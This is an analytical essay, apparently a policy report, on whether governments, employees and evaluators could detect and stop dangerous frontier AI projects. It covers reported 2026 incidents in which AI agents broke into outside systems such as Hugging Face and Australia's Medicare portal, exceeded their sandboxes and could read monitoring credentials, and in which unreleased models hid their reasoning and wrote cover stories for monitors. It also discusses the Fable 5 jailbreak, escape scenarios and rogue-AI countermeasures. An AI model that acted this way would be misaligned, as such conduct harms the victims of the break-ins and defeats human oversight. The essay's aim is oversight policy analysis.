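In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he expects to notice if he's wrong. Zvi wants him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country and company. Amodei's view is unclear, because he said at Davos in January that he too would prefer a pause that all competitors joined, but his November essay calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

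The blogger Scott Alexander set off a wider debate that month with his essay *Against SURA*. It argues against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that any company, employee or country that takes the danger seriously must stop now, even if everyone else carries on. Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* sets out both sides. Alexander supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and that the best hope would then be Plan C, in which companies build superintelligence anyway and try to make it safe. If the most safety-minded companies and researchers have all left by then, less safety-minded ones will carry out Plan C.

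A simplified calculation brings out what the two sides disagree about. Let $p_1$ be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company builds superintelligence first, $p_2$ the risk if a rival does, and $a$ the chance that the careful company's decision to stop leads everyone else to stop too. Stopping alone reduces the risk when $(1-a)\,p_2 < p_1$, or

$$a > 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Alexander puts the overall risk at 25% and the risk under a really good version of Plan C at about 10%. If those were the figures for a rival and for the careful company, stopping alone would have to persuade everyone else at least 60% of the time, which seems very unlikely. If the careful company's risk were 20%, the figure would fall to 20%. And if it were no safer than its rivals, any chance of persuading them would be enough. (The formula ignores the time that stopping would buy, which helps the case for stopping,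 and the safety research that the company would no longer do, which hurts it.)

So the argument for carrying on depends heavily on the company being much safer than its competitors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander he found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, $p_1$ is close to $p_2$ and the company loses little by stopping. The companies' C+ grades, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in the same summer, also make it hard to believe that any of them is many times safer than the others.

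Zvi doesn't think the decision should rest on such a calculation alone. He rejects the argument that it's fine to build something that might kill everyone because someone else would otherwise build it. He also thinks Alexander underestimates how much people achieve when they leave a company and say why. But he agrees that nobody can be confident which plan will succeed, and that it makes sense to prepare for both. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also published a reply in favour of stopping.

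A company could avoid the risk of stopping alone by promising to stop if all its rivals did. Anthropic raised the option of a pause in June. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, dismissed it in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* as "cost-free" rhetoric about something the company never planned to do. His criticism is fair if nobody expects the condition to be met. A conditional promise would mean more if Anthropic named the rivals and the evidence it would accept that they had stopped.

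Altman took a different position when OpenAI paused in August, saying that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). The following months give a little evidence of how far such an example spreads. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed pauses and endorsed a slower pace, but Anthropic released new models after OpenAI stopped training in September, and Google released new models while Anthropic was delaying its next one. These pauses were partial and lasted weeks or months, and both companies kept selling their existing models. No leading developer has shut down its frontier work and publicly explained why, which might influence rivals and governments much more.

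## Whether outsiders would know in time

A government, court or rival can't stop a dangerous project it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September, and only because OpenAI emailed it. Similarly, outsiders learn about unreleased models when the developer decides to tell them.

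### Why the strongest models stay inside

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a company might gain more by using a very capable model itself than by selling it. AI researchers are the scarcest staff an AI company has, and a model that could do their work might give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of millions. Releasing the model would let competitors use it too. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to use some of their most advanced models only internally, possibly for as long as the models are in service.

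In April 2025, there was little evidence about how AI companies used their models internally, because they published so little about it. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The start-up Safe Superintelligence planned to have only one product, a safe superintelligence, so it would presumably keep every earlier model private.

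Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said it often trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which implies that outsiders now miss about as much progress during six months of private use as they would have missed in a full year then.

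*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives further reasons for companies not to talk about what they use internally. News of a large training run could tip off competitors long before release. If a company revealed that it was moving computing power into its own research, its rivals might move theirs too. A detailed description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. A company that admits its models work for long periods without supervision may attract regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity.

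The paper proposes that companies give the public a summary and show the details confidentially to regulators or auditors. This would deal with most worries about competitors and attackers. It wouldn't help a company worried about the regulators themselves, and the paper concedes that regulators might find a company's practices concerning. Public disclosure has been getting worse. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models.

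By November 2026, safety concerns had become another reason not to release models. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

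These sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with them on the main point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

If companies do keep their best models to themselves, they will satisfy anyone who asks only that they not release a dangerous system. But the users, independent researchers and journalists who might have noticed a problem won't have access to those models. So withholding a model to prevent misuse also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether its developer is losing control of it.

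### Who found the incidents of 2026

The table shows how long it took for five incidents, or groups of incidents, to come to light.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
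| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of 141,000 test runs | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | – | – | 18 September |
| Meta's Muse broke into another company | – | – | – | 5 August |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates of publication for the last three rows, but not when the companies discovered the break-ins or told the victims, so those entries are dashes. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's break-ins went back to April.

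All five happened while companies were testing models or using them for their own research, so holding back a release would not have prevented any of them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had left them off during its own tests to measure the models' full abilities.

No regulator is known to have found any of these incidents. Google disclosed its three only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, at least 110 days after they happened. Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. One company's disclosure may have prompted others to check their own records. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that they hadn't checked very thoroughly before.

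Hugging Face detected the intruder within days and reported it to the police. But when it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible and thought it might be an open-weight model or a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed. The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an unrelated alert led it to find stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help.

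Outsiders also had difficulty working out whose AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported on 28 September that the agents' methods resembled those of OpenAI agents in other incidents, but it couldn't say confidently whose they were. Victims and researchers can therefore learn a lot about an attack without finding out which project needs to be stopped.

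### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July another alert led them to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

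The earliest of these signs came 46 days before agents got into Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't know about the agents' messages to one another or how much they mattered. The detection lag lasts until someone able to act learns of an event, so it can be long even when other people in the same company already know.

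The agents could also have made themselves harder to catch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Redwood Research, which helped investigate, thought the agents were trying to get a high score on their test and weren't following a longer-term plan, according to Nolan. A system trying to stay hidden might have used the credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

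### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare case has the most complete timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. The dates below are Australian and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
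| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The public finds out | 97 |

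(The government's figure of 84 days, in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.)

OpenAI recorded the incident after more than half of the 97 days had passed. This part of the delay is fairly easy to understand, since OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the break-in but Australia didn't, are harder to excuse. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Altman had admitted the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

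The government was mostly responsible for the last two weeks of delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which received many hoaxes. The government's own systems had also not noticed the intruder in June, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says investigators will look into why.

Whether delays like these matter depends on how quickly harm becomes irreversible. Suppose a government needs a week to decide what to do and another week to do it. The whole response would take 23 days including the nine it took to connect OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack, or 106 days including the 92 it took to reach the Australian prime minister's office. As far as is known, neither delay caused irreversible harm, because the agents did limited damage and weren't trying to spread.

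A more capable system might not leave that much time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The agents at Hugging Face moved from one compromised machine into several internal networks over a single weekend. With agents that fast, even a 23-day delay would probably be too long.

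These figures probably make detection look better than it is, because they include only the incidents that someone found. If an agent broke into a company in March and nobody has noticed, the lag is still growing and isn't included in the figures. But OpenAI and Anthropic have added automatic monitoring since the summer, so they should catch similar behaviour sooner.

### What outsiders can see

A frontier project is too big to hide completely. If it uses 100,000 AI chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it draws 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. The developer has to find land, arrange a grid connection and order chips from one of a few suppliers, which keep records of their customers. Satellites can photograph the building, and analysts can estimate its power use from its cooling equipment.

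From above, though, the building looks much the same whatever its chips are doing. Photographs don't show better algorithms or the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which can give a model dangerous abilities without any new construction. If a company used 2,000 of its 100,000 chips for such training, they would draw 3 megawatts, or 2% of the site's power, and the change would be very hard to tell apart from an ordinary rise in demand.

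Size also becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many chips to build a model with given abilities. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Those 1,200 chips would draw less than 2 megawatts, and thousands of ordinary buildings each use that much. Outsiders would therefore have a better chance of noticing the first project to build such a model than later ones that need far fewer chips.

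A defender of the objection can reply that the first project matters most, and that it will always be among the largest. Outsiders may not know what is happening inside each big data centre, but they know where the big data centres are and who owns them. That is a real advantage because inspectors would know where to go, although they still wouldn't know when.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal use but can get it only through oversight. American nuclear regulators avoid this by stationing inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their plans before testing a new drug on people. Both arrangements apply before a product reaches the market, whereas AI regulation mostly applies only afterward.

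### A weapons programme with thousands of staff

The Soviet Union kept the purpose of a very large project secret for about 15 years. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medicines but also worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the late 1980s Biopreparat had roughly 30,000 employees at dozens of sites.

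Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty but badly underestimated the scale of its violations. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that makes vaccines looks a lot like one that makes weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, part of the wider weapons programme, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible.

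Insiders revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what it was doing. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

A simple model helps to compare this with an AI project. If $N$ people know a secret and each independently has a chance $p$ of revealing it in any year, the chance that it survives for $t$ years is roughly

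$$e^{-Npt},$$

and the first disclosure comes after $1/(Np)$ years on average. Suppose that an average of 10,000 people understood what Biopreparat was for. Over 15 years that makes 150,000 person-years of knowing the secret, with a single senior defector at the end. The Soviet Union achieved this with closed borders and a secret police force, neither of which is available to a company in San Francisco.

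Employees of AI companies talk far more readily, as Mills found. If 200 people know about a dangerous model and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the secret lasts six months on average. If 20 know, it lasts five years. Companies are using AI to do more and more of their research. A project that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could expose it, and the AI systems that replace them may not report anything.

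Biopreparat shows that outsiders can know about an organisation, photograph its buildings and even see one of its accidents without understanding what it is doing. A data centre's work is even harder to identify from outside than a vaccine plant's, because the same chips can switch from harmless to dangerous work in minutes. But Biopreparat is famous because it stayed hidden for so long, so it isn't evidence of how often large projects stay secret. It is also a much better comparison for a secret state project than for OpenAI or Google.

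### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and New York will introduce a 72-hour limit in January that starts at the same point. If similar rules had required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, the government would have known by 27 August under a 15-day limit, two weeks earlier than it did, or by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, nearly four weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

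California's law probably didn't cover the break-in at the statistics website, because it mostly defines critical safety incidents by death, injury or a serious increase in the risk of catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. Developers also send their reports to the state's emergency office, which has no particular duty to pass them on to the Australian government.

A rule limited to serious harm has a bigger drawback for loss of control, since it leaves out near misses. The most useful report in 2026 would have been about OpenAI's agents in May or June, before they broke into Hugging Face. To require that report, a law would have to cover agents that get around their restrictions even when nobody is hurt. Developers might then send in thousands of trivial reports, and a regulator would need enough staff to find the important ones. OpenAI's security team misjudged an alert even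 though it had only its own alerts to deal with.

California and New York ask for some regular information about developers' internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper explain that developers have to give the state a quarterly summary of their risk assessments, but not the underlying test results, and that nobody independently checks the summaries. A company could train a model, use it for two months and retire it between summaries. New York will also make large developers register, so the state will know which companies to watch but not what models they have.

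OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare incident. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI puts cases that affect someone else on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission. Waiting to announce a security hole until its owner has fixed it makes sense, but OpenAI could have told the owner privately on the day it found out. A legal duty to do that, with a staffed phone line to call, would have helped Australia more than a faster public report.

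### Employees who speak out

For 29 days, OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in and the Australian government didn't. Any employee who had seen the record could have told the government during that time. People who raise the objection have this kind of disclosure in mind when they count employees among those who would stop a dangerous project.

Kwon and Casper found that California's act protects some employees who report dangers, while New York's has no such provision. California's protection applies to staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who comes across something alarming by chance.

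Companies can also make it expensive for employees to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, left without signing. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

Even so, Axios (2026) reported in February that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were quitting in protest or publicly voicing serious concerns, and the accounts in November came from people familiar with the companies' private debates. A company in an open society would find it hard to keep a model completely secret if it frightened hundreds of staff.

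An employee can only report a danger they recognise, though. At OpenAI in June, the staff who investigated the alert had all the access they needed and thought the test could continue. Better legal protection wouldn't have changed their minds. It might have helped someone on the team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May, if that person had tried to raise it without success, but there is no sign that this happened.

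Officials also need to know which model to ask about and what it did in which test. A general warning that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to control doesn't include those details. A regulator with the power to demand documents could start from the warning and find out the rest. Without that power, it would have to wait for another leak, and a leak technical enough to be useful might also help rivals and thieves. Whistleblower laws can reduce that risk by protecting people who take the details to a regulator instead of publishing them.

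### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company don't have to wait for a leak or a report to learn of a problem. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, who would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

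That autumn, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff, which allowed it to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up and to conclude that AI was responsible for much of the change. A government would want to know this if it feared that AI systems were starting to build their own successors, and it couldn't find out from satellite pictures. A METR researcher, David Rein, had earlier spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, he found several weaknesses that were new to the company.

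How much evaluators learn depends on who decides what they examine. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three earlier warnings came before that period. OpenAI disclosed them in its technical report, but another company might have chosen the same dates and left the warnings out, and its evaluators would have had no way to tell.

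An outside evaluator at OpenAI with live access to security alerts could have objected on 27 June and again on 5 July. The evaluator might have made the same mistake as the staff, but an outsider has less reason to want a test to continue. If both teams had been willing to talk, the evaluator might also have connected the alert with what the other team saw in May.

Evaluators would probably not have found the Medicare break-in much sooner, because it was one event among billions of runs. Anthropic's review covered far fewer runs, 141,000. If each of its three break-ins appeared in just one run, an evaluator who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them, and would have to read about 29,000 for an even chance. Evaluators therefore need to run their own automated searches through a company's records, because reading sample transcripts isn't enough.

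Once a company has found a problem, evaluators could help much more. If one had been at OpenAI on 12 August with permission to contact victims, Australia could have known within a day or two. A contract or law would have to grant that permission, because an evaluator who reports to the company's management can otherwise warn others only if the company allows it.

For now, companies choose their evaluators, set the terms and can end the arrangement. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would at least stop the least careful companies from opting out. A foreign government running a secret project wouldn't let evaluators in, so outsiders would probably depend on spies and defectors, as they did with Biopreparat.

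## Whether outsiders could stop a project in practice

By early December 2026, a government had forced a frontier model off the market only once. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Officials had heard about the problem only the day before. This is the best available evidence that outsiders would step in.

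### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying system with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

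Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government found out partly by luck. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

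On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. in Washington they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things, and left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

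CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered foreign citizens on its own staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone's access.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). An official quoted by Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used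 Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations (Fortune, 2026).

### How the models came back

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

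Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to major new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

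Fable probably wasn't much more dangerous than models that stayed on sale. Anthropic tested eight other models, including one of its smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But it shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert, and she also thought the government's response went far beyond what the report justified. David Sacks, a White House adviser, disagreed and said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

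Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that this dispute misses the point, because if Fable isn't powerful enough to justify drastic action, one of its successors soon will be. That is a good reason for a government to have the power to stop a model, but it doesn't help officials decide which model to stop. In June they may have picked one that posed little extra danger. The case is therefore much better evidence that a government can act quickly than that it can choose the right model.

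### What the order left alone

Anthropic could still sell its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with comparable cyber abilities, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

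The order also left Americans free to use Fable. The shutdown was complete only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that any American could have passed the model's answers to someone abroad.

Anthropic also kept the weights, and Lutnick's letter did not stop it from training a successor or letting American staff use the models internally. Cutting off customers was most of what was needed to prevent misuse by strangers, but the order would have left most of the risk of loss of control in place.

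A company that fought such an order might win. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

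### Why it was so quick

Fable was a public model, so Amazon's researchers could test it and everyone could see when it disappeared. It was also a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut off access without having to recover any copies. The flaw was specific enough for Amazon to demonstrate and for Anthropic to fix in about two weeks. Anthropic is an American company, and it complied within five hours with an order it thought was wrong. Its customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so the shutdown disrupted them much less than losing every Claude model would have.

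The government also had time to prepare. It had threatened Anthropic with export controls over Mythos a couple of weeks earlier, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports, and the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Commerce then skipped any review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law didn't require one (S&P Global (2026)). This saved time, but a review might have let another agency check whether older models could write the same exploit.

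### Cruise and the missing video

California took longer to suspend Cruise in 2023 because the regulator didn't have all the facts. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

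The next day Cruise staff met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. The firm also found that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

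| | Claude Fable 5 | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| From the release or crash until officials had the key facts | 2 days | 11 days |
| From then until the order | 1 day | 11 days |
| From the order until it took effect | Under 5 hours | Immediately |

Cruise couldn't hide for long that its car had dragged a pedestrian, because it happened on a public street, where police, firefighters and other regulators were collecting evidence. An AI company testing a model on its own computers has no such witnesses. The DMV could also suspend a company's permit for misrepresenting safety information, without having to determine exactly how dangerous its cars were. California's frontier AI law doesn't require a permit, so the state has no permit to suspend when a developer misleads it.

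Cruise's cars kept driving with the same fault during those 22 days, and at worst they might have injured several more people. If a regulator took as long to act on a system that was copying itself, the copies could have spread everywhere by then.

### Harder projects to stop

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, thousands of people could have had copies by the 12th, and Lutnick's order would have come too late. Export rules might not have applied either, since they exempt software that is already widely available. If officials had found and erased 99.9% of 10,000 copies, ten would have been left, and anyone who had one could have made more. Even if the ability to write the exploit in Anthropic's tests was dangerous, shutting down Fable couldn't take it away from anyone, because Kimi K2.7 was among the models that wrote it. Kimi is made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known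 for publishing its models' weights.

A letter from the Commerce Department also has no legal force in China. To stop a Chinese project, the United States would have to rely on chip controls, persuasion or sabotage, which are slower than a letter or far more dangerous. Most other governments have no such authority over any leading developer. British and Japanese users lost Fable because of a US decision. If the United States had instead left a truly dangerous model running, their governments could have done little beyond trying to block it at home.

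When a government runs the dangerous project itself, the officials who would normally intervene are in charge of it. They can also classify the information that courts would need to intervene and that legislators would need to decide whether to cut off funding. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about an enormous, unexplained plant at Hanford in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it belonged to a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. After becoming president in 1945, he learned that the plant made plutonium for atomic bombs.

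If a private company uses a model only internally, outsiders such as Amazon's staff cannot find flaws in it. Even if an employee warned the government and officials ordered the company to stop, no outsider would see the model go offline, and the company could switch it back on the following week. Fable's users, by contrast, could confirm immediately that it had gone offline. To verify a shutdown of an internal model, officials would need inspectors on site or trustworthy records of what the company's computers were running. Export controls would also be a poor tool, because they would keep foreign staff away from the model while American staff carried on. Rozenshtein warns that the excluded researchers might be the ones needed to fix it.

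Stopping a project is also harder if nobody can say exactly what is wrong. Amazon could demonstrate its jailbreak, but evidence that a model has dangerous aims might consist of a few suspicious transcripts, which its developer could explain away. Officials would have to act on weaker evidence, with no obvious test for when to let the project resume.

### A system outside its developer's machines

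In all these cases, somebody knows where the computers are. But if an AI system has copied itself onto machines around the world, even a developer that cooperates fully may be unable to shut it down.

Officials might not know at first that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played the president's senior security advisers responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it. A government that wrongly blamed China would lose time and might start a war.

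In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme responses: shutting down the global internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area, and building specialised AI to fight the rogue system. In principle, one country could try any of them alone and at short notice. Vermeer's preliminary conclusion is that existing tools may not be enough. The internet shutdown and the pulse would do enormous harm to people and still might not eliminate the AI, while a specialised AI could itself get out of control.

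A defender of the objection can reply that the first escaped systems would probably be easier to deal with than this. A frontier model needs servers with many expensive AI chips, so it can't run on an ordinary hijacked laptop, and fairly few companies own most of those servers. If they searched their machines quickly, they might find every copy. This hope seems reasonable for an early escape, but less so as smaller models grow more capable.

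Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates disasters in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. To prepare for the second kind, he recommends investing in resilience now, to limit what an AI could attack. Outsiders would have to do nearly all of that work before anyone knew which project would make it necessary.

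### Time needed and time available

Officials took about three days to notice, decide and act in the Fable case, and 22 days in the Cruise case. Nobody knows how much time they would have to stop a dangerous AI project, but recursive self-improvement would probably reduce it.

Suppose a project has $W$ months of research left, measured at its present speed, before its AI becomes impossible to stop. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research every $d$ months, the work is finished after $T$ months, where

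$$\int_0^T 2^{t/d}\,dt = W, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \frac{d}{\ln 2}\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{W \ln 2}{d}\right).$$

The table gives the results for a project with 12 months of research left.

| How often research speed doubles | Time until nobody can stop the system | Time left when half the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 months | 6 months |
| Every 12 months | 9.1 months | 4.0 months |
| Every 6 months | 7.5 months | 3.0 months |
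| Every 3 months | 5.7 months | 2.0 months |
| Every month | 3.2 months | 26 days |

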